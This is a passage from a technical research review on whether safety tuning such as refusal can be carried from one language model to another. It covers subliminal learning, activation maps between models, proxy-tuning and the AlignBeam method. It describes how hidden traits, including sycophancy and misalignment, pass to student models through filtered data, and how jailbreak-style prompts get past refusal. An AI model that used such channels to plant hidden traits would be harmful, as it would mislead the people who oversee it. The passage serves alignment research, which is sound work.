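A second reason to think that tuning is specific to one model comes from *subliminal learning*, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025. An experimenter gives a *teacher* model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, and asks it to continue lists of numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format. The experimenter then fine-tunes a *student*, a copy of the same model without the trait, on the remaining answers, and the student often names the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

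The effect can be very large. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with Qwen2.5 7B. The original model chose the cat in 3.1% of 2,000 answers, and a student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher chose it in 2.9%. The student trained on numbers from the teacher biased toward cats chose it in 91.1%.

Cloud, Le and colleagues found that traits passed from teacher to student when the two shared a starting model, and generally did not otherwise. An advocate of the model-specific view would say that the teacher's numbers encode the trait in a form specific to that starting model. If fine-tuning can instill a love of cats in a form that has no effect on another model, it may instill refusal in the same way.

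Li and colleagues also reproduced the contrast in a small handwritten-digit classifier. They gave the network extra outputs with no assigned meaning and trained the teacher only on the digits. The student then learned to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, without seeing a digit or a label. It classified 75.16% of digits correctly if it started from the teacher's initial weights and 9.52% if it didn't, which is no better than guessing.

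### Why a shared start helps

Cloud, Le and colleagues also proved a theorem that accounts for this pattern. A simple version starts both models at weights $\theta_0$ and lets tuning move the teacher by a small step $d$. The student then trains to match the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs, which can be anything. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights, taken at $\theta_0$. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $Jd$. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, moves the student by

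$$\Delta = \eta J^\top J d$$

The part of this movement that lies along the teacher's own step has the sign of

$$d \cdot \Delta = \eta \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so the student can't move against the teacher's step, whatever the inputs are. If $d$ was itself a gradient step on some loss, such as one that rewards praise of cats, then to first order $\Delta$ lowers that loss too, or at worst leaves it unchanged.

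The guarantee fails if the student starts from different weights, where the derivatives are $J_1$. Most of the difference between the two models' outputs is then unrelated to the trait. The trait's contribution moves the student by $\eta J_1^\top J d$, and the inner product of this step with $d$ is $\eta\,(J_1 d)\cdot(J d)$, which can be positive, negative or zero.

The theorem assumes that the student starts at or very near the teacher's starting point and takes a single small training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result that doesn't guarantee alignment over a whole training run, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) makes the same point. Li and colleagues extend the analysis to many steps, but only by treating the disturbing terms as noise that averages out. More importantly for this question,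 the theorem shows that a shared start is sufficient but not that it is necessary, so it doesn't settle whether traits can pass between unrelated models.

Experiments in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) also support the idea of a private code. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B. The noise should have weakened the effect if the lists carried ordinary associations, such as extra nines because cats have nine lives. This suggests that accidental features of the weights carry much of the signal, though Hadley and Gultepe accept that the result doesn't rule out other carriers.

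Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the effect largely to one activation direction. The teacher's instruction shifts its activations along that direction, and the student learns to shift its own in nearly the same way. Some effects of adding the direction would make sense in any model, such as more talk of cats, while others are specific to one model, such as a slight preference for certain numbers. Adding directions from Qwen2.5 7B made that model better at predicting its own biased number lists, but adding directions from OLMo 3 7B made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's lists. Between two versions of OLMo 3 7B, the directions helped in every case, as one would expect if the effect depends on shared lineage.

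One direction may not be enough for more complex changes. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student learned to count letters better from its teacher's unrelated data, reaching 59.8% accuracy. The best steering vector raised accuracy only from 27.3% to 48.8%, and no system prompt the researchers found matched the student. Subliminal learning can therefore pass on some skills that are hard to bring out with a prompt.

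### Transfer between unrelated models

Subliminal learning does not require a shared starting point, contrary to earlier claims. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned students on number lists from teachers that differed from them in initial weights, the order or content of pretraining data, model size, or architecture. They found statistically significant transfer in every condition. The table below gives the share of students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student, and the median gain among those students.

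| Teacher and student | Above every control | Median gain among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Most of the effect still depends on sharing a model. The medians leave out every student that failed to beat the controls, so they overstate the effect, most of all for pairs of different models. The second row matters for how lineage is defined. Two models that began from the same random weights aren't independent by the standard of Zhu and colleagues, yet changing only the order of the data removed most of the transfer. The gap was smaller within the OLMo family, where the median was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 for models with different initial weights and data.

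Tang and colleagues got much stronger transfer between models by training the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in 13 of the 30 the unrelated teacher was more effective than one built from the student's own base model. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, leaving out the animal names removed almost all transfer from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one. The transfer between models here therefore seems to come mainly from an open preference for certain words rather than a hidden code.

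A failure to pass a trait to another model through filtered number lists is weak evidence against transferring alignment with a logit delta. On a harmful prompt, the delta explicitly raises the scores of the words that begin a refusal. The number lists carry far less information, because the experimenter has deliberately removed everything that could be expected to mean something to another model.

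Preference data offers a wider channel. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used a selection method by Aden-Ali and colleagues. They took 740,000 existing pairs of better and worse answers and scored each pair by how much an instruction $s$, such as an order to flatter the user, increased a teacher's preference for the better answer $y^+$ over the worse one $y^-$:

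$$w = \log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x, s)}{p(y^- \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p(y^- \mid x)}$$

The score used to select pairs has the same form as a difference in implicit reward. The teacher, OLMo 2 1B, replaces the tuned model when it is given an instruction and the base model when it is not. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made four other models more sycophantic, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and training on a set selected with a malicious instruction made them more misaligned. A change in a small model's scores can thus influence models of other families through ordinary text. But the four models were already tuned assistants, so the experiment doesn't show that the same method could install refusal in a base model.

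Failures to transfer are also hard to interpret, because subliminal learning is fragile even within one model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all of Qwen2.5 7B's weights, although Tang and colleagues later produced it by training all the weights of a much smaller Pythia model. It also depends on the wording around the question. One Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt from its training and in 12.9% with an empty one.

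Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe report rates near 100% in Llama 3.1 8B with a larger dataset and different training settings. Hu and colleagues help explain the conflict. Their two Llama 3 students barely changed under the usual training method, yet a search for the prompt that best explained the number lists recovered the teacher's favourite animal. The preference appeared when the researchers trained only the student's embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors. The number lists therefore contained the information, and a student that fails to acquire a trait may have been trained the wrong way. Some failures between different models could have the same cause.

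### When the recipient has nothing to act on

A delta won't work in a recipient that lacks what it acts on, even if the two models' coordinates match perfectly. Suppose tuning trained the donor to refuse by strengthening the link between an internal signal for dangerous requests and the words "I can't". A base model that hadn't learned to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones would have no such signal. The transferred link would either do nothing or respond to something else and make the model refuse harmless requests.

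Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning depends on existing representations in this way. Blank and colleagues used the same procedure to try to pass a preference for each of 16 animals to student models. In Qwen2.5 7B, the activation directions for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made the model name the animal, and the students didn't acquire those four preferences. Across all 16 animals, the strength of the direction predicted how well the preference transferred, with a rank correlation of about 0.75. The researchers conclude that the model represents some traits too weakly for the method to work.

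How far the recipient has been pretrained also matters. Tang and colleagues paired checkpoints from different points in Pythia's 143,000-step pretraining. Teachers built on the 2,000-step checkpoint could pass a preference to students built on checkpoints from 8,000 steps onwards. Almost nothing passed in the other direction, even though the later teachers had the stronger preference. The asymmetry also appears between finished models of different sizes. The 160-million-parameter Pythia passed its preference to every larger version up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. If alignment deltas behave the same way, moving one from Llama to Qwen could succeed while the reverse fails, and testing only one direction would be misleading.

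This is probably the hardest objection to answer with better engineering, but it also has the weakest evidence for the models that matter. A checkpoint at 2,000 steps has had less than 2% of its pretraining, and a preference for giraffes is minor compared with the difference between dangerous and harmless requests. Large base models have all been trained on a great deal of text about crime, weapons and injury, and some of them already refuse some harmful requests. A logit delta requires even less of the recipient, because the donor pair runs alongside it and detects the danger. For weight deltas and activation directions, the objection fails if strong base models come to represent much the same things, because their differences would then be largely in coordinates, which a fitted map might be able to translate.

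## The case that the change can move once internal representations are matched

The middle view is that an alignment delta can transfer if it is first converted to fit the recipient model's internal representations. Each pretraining run produces its own units and axes, so the numbers in a delta are specific to the donor model, but their effect may have an equivalent in any model that represents the same things. If so, a raw delta should fail in an unrelated model and a converted one should work, more reliably the better the two models' activations match. Matching activations would help most directly with transferring activation directions, though *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* also uses matched activations to convert weight deltas.

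### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known reason to expect internal representations to match across models. It proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name compares texts and images to the shadows seen by the prisoners in Plato's cave, and the hypothesis is that better models recover more of the world behind them. The paper argues that models converge because few representations can serve many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

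The hypothesis concerns how similar a model makes any two inputs. If $f(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, the *kernel* is the table of all the products

$$K(x_i, x_j) = f(x_i) \cdot f(x_j)$$

Two models with exactly the same kernel can have different activations, but a rotation or reflection will turn one model's activations into the other's. If the hypothesis held in its strongest form, with exactly equal kernels, such a map would therefore always exist.

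The evidence that different models form similar internal representations is weak. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, found each item's ten nearest neighbours in a language model and in a vision model, and measured the overlap. Better language models overlapped more with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. The paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

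The hypothesis also doesn't cover whether models use their representations in the same way. Developers decide which requests a model should refuse, and nothing about the world leads two developers to the same decision. At most, convergence could give two models a common representation of, say, a request for help with a weapon, which a borrowed delta could then act on.

Later work has narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wider and deeper networks get higher similarity scores by chance, and corrected for this by shuffling which items belong together. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.89 to 0.39 on a measure based on the best rotation, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure based on shared neighbours. You, Jang and colleagues (2026),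 in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that models also share the large-scale pattern of which items are related, but that the distances between items match much less. A rotation preserves every distance, so it can't reconcile two spaces whose distances differ, while a general linear map can at least stretch some axes.

These disputes are mostly about pairing text with images, which is harder than pairing two language models. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the overlap between a text model and an image model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the pool of possible neighbours grew from 1,024 items to 15 million. The overlap stayed stable for pairs of models that handle the same kind of data, so their criticism only slightly weakens the case for matching Llama with Qwen.

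### Fitting a map

To fit a map, researchers run the same texts through both models and record activations at one layer of each. If the models share a tokenizer, the states pair up one to one. If they don't, *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) pairs each token in one model with the first token in the other that ends at the same character or later.

In the "flag carrier" example, this rule pairs the donor's state after "car" with the recipient's state after "carrier", which reflects four more letters. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) avoids such mismatches by moving through all the token sequences in parallel and recording states only where every model has covered exactly the same text. It therefore skips the donor's state after "car", which has no counterpart in the recipient.

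The layers also need pairing, since the models may differ in depth. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fix a layer in one model and choose the layer in the other whose activations correlate best with it. Gröger and colleagues point out that searching many pairs of layers for the best score inflates that score. The map therefore needs testing on texts that weren't used to choose the layers.

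The simplest map is linear. Put the donor's paired states in the rows of a matrix $A$ and the recipient's in the rows of $B$, then solve

$$\min_{M,\,b}\; \lVert AM^\top + \mathbf{1}b^\top - B \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert M \rVert_F^2$$

The first term is the total squared error, where $b$ is an offset added to every state. The second term penalizes large entries in $M$, which would fit noise. For Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, whose states contain 3,584 and 4,096 numbers respectively, $M$ has 14.7 million entries. Gorbett and Jana fit it on about 1.55 million pairs of tokens.

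A small neural network can capture curved relationships that a matrix can't. Huh and colleagues mention LLaVA, which feeds images to a language model through a two-layer network. The drawback for moving a delta is that a nonlinear map $g$ doesn't map a direction $s$ to one fixed direction. The change it produces, $g(h+s) - g(h)$, depends on the starting state $h$, so the same donor direction produces a different change at every position in the text.

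Even with a linear map, steering directions and probes transfer differently. A steering direction, which changes a behaviour, goes through the map from donor to recipient. A *probe* is a direction $w$ that detects something, such as a harmful request, by computing the score $w \cdot h$ from the model's state $h$. Using the donor's probe on the recipient requires translating the recipient's states back into the donor's space, so *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* maps the probe with the transpose of the reverse map, $M_{B \to A}^\top w$. The two methods can give different vectors, so a probe that works well in the recipient doesn't prove that the matching steering direction will.

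### Rotation as the strictest map

Fitting only a rotation or reflection removes most of the freedom to invent a match. Mathematicians call this the *orthogonal Procrustes problem*. After subtracting the average state from each model's activations, one looks for

$$Q^* = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert B - AQ^\top \rVert_F^2$$

*Rotate2Think* (2026) gives the solution that Peter Schönemann published in 1966. It uses the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection):

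$$B^\top A = U \Sigma V^\top, \qquad Q^* = UV^\top$$

The solution keeps the rotations and discards the stretch $\Sigma$. In the expanded squared error, the only term that depends on $Q$ is $-2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma V^\top Q^\top U)$. The matrix $V^\top Q^\top U$ is orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1. The error is smallest when these entries all equal 1, which makes the matrix the identity and gives $Q = UV^\top$.

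Take two models whose states have only two numbers. On four texts the donor's states are $(10,0)$, $(-10,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and the recipient's are $(0,10)$, $(0,-10)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$. Then

$$B^\top A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ 200 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q^* = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is a quarter turn. If the donor's refusal direction is $(0,1)$, the recipient's version is $(-1,0)$. Adding the raw direction $(0,1)$ to the recipient would have pushed it along its own second axis, which corresponds to the donor's first axis and not to refusal.

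*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists equal widths among the method's requirements. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* avoids this requirement by keeping only as many matched axes as the narrower model has, so if the donor is wider, some of its directions have no counterpart and are lost. A rotation can be enough when the models differ only in their random initialization. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* cites a study of such image classifiers in which a rotation aligned the later layers as accurately as a general linear map did.

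### Reading one model's states through another's output

Gorbett and Jana tested linear maps between language models of different families. Their hybrid runs all of the donor's layers and maps the final state into the recipient's space. It then chooses the next token using the recipient's *output head*, the matrix that turns a final state into token scores. They fitted each map on 4,000 examples without changing either model. Two language models then graded the answers to 100 everyday instructions from 1 to 10.

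| Donor and output head | Tokens that match exactly | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 4.47 |
| Mistral Nemo, Qwen2.5 14B | 67.2% | 4.13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Mistral Nemo | 67.2% | 1.86 |
| Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 12B | 22.7% | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B | 100% | 1.83 |
| Llama 3 8B alone | – | 7.05 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B alone | – | 4.00 |

The better hybrids wrote coherent text across families, which is striking for a single matrix, but they were only about as good as an unaided model with half a billion parameters. Among 23 pairs of larger models, the grade correlated at 0.90 with the share of matching tokens and at 0.82 with vocabulary overlap. Vocabulary overlap can't fully explain the grades, though, because Mistral Nemo and Qwen2.5 14B did well in one direction and badly in the other.

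Every hybrid whose donor had fewer than 2 billion parameters failed at this task, even when the tokenizers were identical. Small models can write passable text by themselves, so the loss must occur in the translation. On multiple-choice questions, a large donor worked well with a small model's output head. Qwen2.5 7B answered 70 of 100 MMLU questions correctly by itself and 68 through the output head of Gemma 3 270M, which scored 22 alone.

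That last result also shows that the recipient does little in these hybrids. The donor processes all the input, and the recipient only converts the donor's final state into tokens. That state is largely a prediction of the next token, so vocabulary overlap probably matters more there than it would in earlier layers. But a transferred refusal direction has to be added at an earlier layer and change what the recipient computes afterward.

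Gorbett and Jana tried earlier layers, and accuracy fell to zero at every depth up to three quarters of the way through the model. They conclude that only the last one or two layers match. But the test apparently sends the mapped states straight to the output head, skipping the layers that would normally process them, so Llama's own middle-layer states might fail it too.

Chen and colleagues ran a fairer version, in which the recipient's remaining layers process the linearly mapped state, but they tested it only within model families. Mapping from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave a prediction loss of 3.08 (lower is better), compared with 3.07 and 2.77 for the two models alone. Mapping from Gemma 2 2B to 9B gave a loss of 3.28, clearly worse than the 2.52 and 2.36 for those models alone, so a linear map can make predictions considerably worse even within a family.

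### One dictionary for four families

Ognev and colleagues looked for common structure in another way, using a *sparse autoencoder*. This rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, or *features*, from a long learned list. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as a topic or a type of word. Researchers normally train a separate list for each model, but their version, SharedSAE, uses a single list for the base models of Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 at around a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder to translate into and out of the shared list.

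The shared list captured 80.3% of the variation in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate lists. Features computed from one model could also reconstruct about 75% of the variation in another model's activations, once the researchers supplied the size of those activations. This reconstruction was more accurate than the best linear map between the raw activations on all twelve ordered pairs of models. These are base models from four families, so the result is directly relevant to the recipients that matter most here.

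Some of the agreement comes from the training, which rewards rebuilding one model's activations from another's. Agreement in what the features mean is better evidence, because the training did not reward it. A description written for a feature in one model usually fitted the others too. The features' effects matched less closely. Scores for how strongly a feature influences the output correlated at only 0.48 between models, and Ognev and colleagues call the functional alignment partial. For example, two models can share a feature for dangerous chemicals that affects their next-word predictions differently.

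They also froze the list and connected Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a tuned model, to it by training only a new encoder and decoder. The frozen list described the model's activations as well as a separate list did. This fits the idea that tuning mostly reuses what base models already represent, but the texts were ordinary educational web pages, so a new feature that appears only when someone asks for something harmful would hardly have affected the score.

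A small experiment posted on an online forum gives a less favourable picture of models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.2 between families and 0.9 between two sizes of Llama. The author then trained a detector of toxic text on one model and used it on another through a linear map. Accuracy was 74% within Llama and 64% from Gemma to Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. The author fitted the map on only 10,000 texts, far fewer than the map has entries, so a poor fit may explain some of the low accuracy. The two results are compatible, because two models can share three quarters of their variation without sharing the part that a toxicity detector needs.

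### A good average fit can miss the direction that matters

The main objection to the middle view is that a linear map can fit most of the variation in activations and still lose the behaviour of interest. In the two-number example, the long axis accounts for 200 of the 202 units of squared variation, so a map that handles it correctly and sends the short axis to zero explains 99% of the variation but removes the refusal direction. Real activations have thousands of axes, and a behaviour that depends on a few of them can vanish with little effect on the average error.

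Gorbett and Jana report something close to this with *embedding models*, which turn a text into a single vector. They used a map to translate a Qwen model's vectors into OpenAI's vector space, then applied a classifier built for OpenAI's vectors to sort questions by the kind of answer they call for. Accuracy was 95.6% when the map was fitted on such questions, but 58.4% when it was fitted on Wikipedia and film reviews. Adding 128 of the questions to the Wikipedia and review data raised accuracy to 83.6%, hardly better than the 82.8% from a new classifier trained on those 128 questions alone. The map clearly depended on the task here, although Gorbett and Jana take their results as a sign that it is largely independent of the task.

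Including harmful requests among the fitting texts helps match how the two models represent those requests, but not necessarily how they respond to them. Suppose an experimenter fits the map between two base models and then applies it to the shift that tuning caused in the donor. If that shift lies along a direction the donor's base model never used, the fitting data contain no information about where it should go, and the penalty on large entries in the map reduces it to roughly zero. The method can therefore transfer only changes built from directions that both base models already use.

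A map can also appear to work for the wrong reason. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) connected layers of small image classifiers and got high accuracy even when the layers came from very different depths. They suspect that the connecting layer had learned a different representation that happened to give similar results. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes connections that succeed by using cues neither model had used before.

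Defenders of the middle view can accept all of this and reply that the right test is whether the recipient's behaviour changes when a donor direction is sent through the map and added to it, not how well the map fits. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* uses this test. It fits a rotation on one set of concepts and steers with others whose word stems don't appear in that set, so memorisation alone can't explain the results.

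Chen and colleagues ran an intervention of this kind from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B, using vectors that make a model reply in a particular European language. The same map transferred the vectors for some languages almost perfectly and failed almost completely for others, with few cases in between. Success with one vector is therefore weak evidence that the map will work for another, such as a vector for refusal.

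## Can differences in output scores carry alignment across tokenizers?

Using a difference in output scores avoids having to match activations, because two models that write the same language can be compared through their text. Differences between their tokenizers are still an obstacle. Researchers have found several ways to handle them, with good results for instruction following and step-by-step reasoning. The results for refusal are less clear, because the most detailed experiment uses a whole tuned model instead of a delta, and a fixed opening phrase works about as well.

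### Proxy-tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, gave the logit delta the form that most later work uses. Their method, *proxy-tuning*, uses the same arithmetic as emulated fine-tuning:

$$\tilde p(v \mid x) = \operatorname{softmax}_v\big[\ell_{\text{recipient}}(v \mid x) + \ell_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x) - \ell_{\text{base}}(v \mid x)\big]$$

Suppose a user makes a harmful request and the reply can begin with only three tokens.

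| | Sure | Sorry | The |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model (recipient), logits | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Small base model, logits | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Small tuned model, logits | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Delta (small tuned minus small base) | −1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Recipient plus delta, logits | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Recipient's probabilities before | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Recipient's probabilities after | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.10 |

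The delta raises the probability of "Sorry" from 0.09 to 0.74. The small tuned model alone would give it 0.86, so the recipient's higher score for "Sure" still has some influence.

Like emulated fine-tuning, the method needs a shared vocabulary. If the recipient's list were "The, Sure, Sorry", adding the delta by position would raise "Sure" to 0.98.

Liu and colleagues took their delta from Llama 2 7B and its tuned chat version and added it to the 13B and 70B base models. The table gives the 70B results and the recovered share, which is calculated from the scores.

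| Test | 70B base | 7B tuned, alone | 70B base plus delta | 70B tuned | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (open instructions), win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen, toxic replies (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, open answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

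The paper reports an average recovered share of 88%, but the 7B tuned model alone would close about 76% of the same gap. The delta gives the large model most of what the 7B tuned model could already do, plus a modest benefit from the large model's greater knowledge. On ToxiGen, where a model is prompted to continue a list of hateful statements, the 7B tuned model alone already reached zero. None of the five tests measures over-refusal.

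Combining the models can also give worse results than using the donor model alone. Adding the delta from a 7B model trained to write Python raised the share of programming problems a 13B base model solved in one set from 33.7% to 65.7%, but the 7B model solved 68.9% by itself.

### From tokens to bytes

Hayase and colleagues convert token predictions to byte predictions with ByteSampler, which gives the probability of every possible next byte after any text. An English letter takes one byte, so in English this amounts to predicting the next letter.

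Text can stop in the middle of a token, which distorts the model's predictions. After "Hello", OLMo 2 1B gives " world" a probability of 0.03. If the text reads "Hello wor", with " wor" as a token, the model gives "ld" only 0.0005. Its tokenizer always encodes " world" as one token, so the split version never appeared in training. To predict the next letter correctly, one has to go back and include the tokens that the text may have only partly spelled out.

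ByteSampler does this with a *valid covering tree*. The tree contains every token sequence that the tokenizer could have produced and that covers all the text so far, with only the last token running past the end. ByteSampler adds up the probabilities of these sequences, grouped by the next byte.

Suppose the recipient in the "flag carrier" example gives "carrier" a probability of 0.2, "car" 0.3 and "pole" 0.5 after "the flag". Once the text reads "the flag car", "pole" is impossible. The tree keeps "carrier", which continues with "r", and "car" followed by a new token, which we assume starts with a space. It leaves out "car" followed by "rier" because the recipient's tokenizer never splits the word that way. The probability that the next byte is "r" is therefore 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3), or 0.4. The donor does split the word that way, so its probability for "r" comes from the token "rier". Both models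 now have a probability for the same next byte, so the delta has an entry where it had none before.

The number of token sequences that cover a text grows exponentially with its length, but most of them are invalid. These tokenizers need to look only a limited distance ahead, so all but the last few tokens are settled. A sequence is valid exactly when every neighbouring pair in it is valid, which makes checking fast. For passages of 100 characters, Hayase and colleagues had to process only 0.72 more tokens on average than with ordinary tokenization. The conversion also keeps the predictions nearly intact, raising OLMo 2 1B's prediction error from 0.85 to 0.87 bits per character.

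Adding a delta byte by byte doesn't give quite the same result as adding it token by token. At the letter "c", the donor's ratio is an average over all the words that could continue from it, weighted by how likely the donor's base model is to choose each one. The recipient may weight those words differently. This is the same look-ahead error that occurs in emulated fine-tuning, but working in bytes introduces it within single words.

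ByteSampler works with the tokenizers of Llama 3, Qwen, OLMo and DeepSeek, among others. It doesn't support the Gemma or Kimi K2 tokenizers, or the older type that Llama 2 uses.

### An OLMo delta in a Llama base model

The experiment closest to this report's question applies the delta between OLMo 2 1B and its tuned version to the Llama 3.1 8B base model.

| Test | Llama base | Tuned OLMo, alone | Llama base plus delta |
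|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 0.88 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU, accuracy | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The donor alone could explain the AlpacaEval result, but not the other two. The comparison includes no directly tuned Llama. Meta's tuned version scores 86.5% on GSM8K in Lin and colleagues' tests of weight-delta transfer. Using that score as the reference, the recovered share is roughly 68%, though the prompts differed.

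The MMLU gain is harder to interpret because the base model's score depends heavily on the prompt. Meta's tuned model scores 72.9%. The delta recovers 70% of the gap between the base and tuned models if the base score is the table's 27.8%, but minus 120% if it is the 66.8% that Lin and colleagues report. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the delta added anything beyond a way of answering.

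GSM8K is better evidence because the prompt included five worked examples. These already showed the base model how to reason and present an answer, and the delta still added 21 points.

Answer format transfers very well. Liu and colleagues trained a 7B donor on GSM8K solutions, which put the final answer after four hash signs. With that donor's delta, more than 99.7% of the large models' answers used this format. Format can also affect whether an answer is right. When asked how much a woman earns from selling eggs, Llama 2 13B answered "$16". With the delta from the tuned chat model, it worked through the problem and reached the correct $18. As the portability view predicts, the base model already had the ability, but it didn't use it without help.

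None of the three tests of the OLMo delta measures refusal, so the experiment doesn't show whether a logit delta can install refusal in a base model with another tokenizer.

### AlignBeam and refusal

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested refusal across tokenizers with a method called AlignBeam. At each of the first few positions in a reply, it takes the 50 tokens that a small tuned model considers most likely and turns each into text. It then cuts that text with the recipient's tokenizer. If the result is a single token, AlignBeam gives it the score

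$$f = \alpha\, p_{\text{donor}} + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{recipient}}$$

with $\alpha$ normally set to 0.5. By default it drops the donor's other tokens, about 12% of them when the models come from different families, and rescales the rest. It writes three openings this way, usually six tokens long, and lets the recipient finish each one alone. A small language model acting as a judge then picks the safest reply.

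AlignBeam never subtracts the donor's base model, so it mixes in the whole tuned model rather than a delta. In the three-token example, an even mix would give "Sorry" a probability of 0.47, halfway between the recipient's 0.09 and the tuned donor's 0.86. The mix also includes any tendency to refuse that the donor had before tuning. In addition, the recipient can't use a token outside the donor's top 50.

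Qwen2.5 3B Instruct was the donor for all five recipients. AdvBench consists of plainly harmful requests, while WildJailbreak contains harmful requests hidden inside longer stories or justifications.

| Recipient | Tokenizer | AdvBench refusals | WildJailbreak refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base model) | different | 17.5% → 94.4% | 13.3% → 19.7% |
| MedLlama 3 8B (medicine) | different | 40.2% → 91.7% | 14.1% → 16.2% |
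| Finance-Llama3 8B (finance) | different | 29.6% → 94.8% | 42.7% → 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B Instruct (mathematics) | different | 11.2% → 80.6% | 11.5% → 15.0% |
| Qwen3 8B (base model) | same | 91.9% → 95.8% | 16.1% → 20.9% |
| Average | | 38.1% → 91.5% | 19.5% → 21.0% |

AlignBeam's gain is 53 points on AdvBench but only 1.5 points on WildJailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B is the most relevant recipient because it is the only untuned base model with a different tokenizer. Qwen3 8B refused more than 90% of AdvBench requests before AlignBeam was applied, so a base model can already refuse often.

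These percentages are the share of replies that contain any of about two dozen phrases, including "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful". A reply that apologises and then gives the dangerous instructions counts as a refusal, while a polite refusal that uses none of the phrases doesn't. With the tuned Llama 3.1 8B as donor, only 7.1% of replies on AdvBench contained one of the phrases, but the benchmark's judge rated 99.6% of them safe. Chawla and colleagues also attribute the finance model's fall on WildJailbreak to wording, but the judge's score for that model fell slightly too, from 43.2% to 41.4%.

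The judges' scores also allow a comparison with Meta's own tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and so a recovered share.

| Test | Base, replies judged safe | With AlignBeam | Meta's tuned version | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 52.5% | 98.3% | 99.8% | 97% |
| HarmBench, standard requests | 49.1% | 91.6% | 95.2% | 92% |
| Sorry-Bench | 34.9% | 74.3% | 83.6% | 81% |
| WildJailbreak | 21.5% | 30.1% | 62.2% | 21% |

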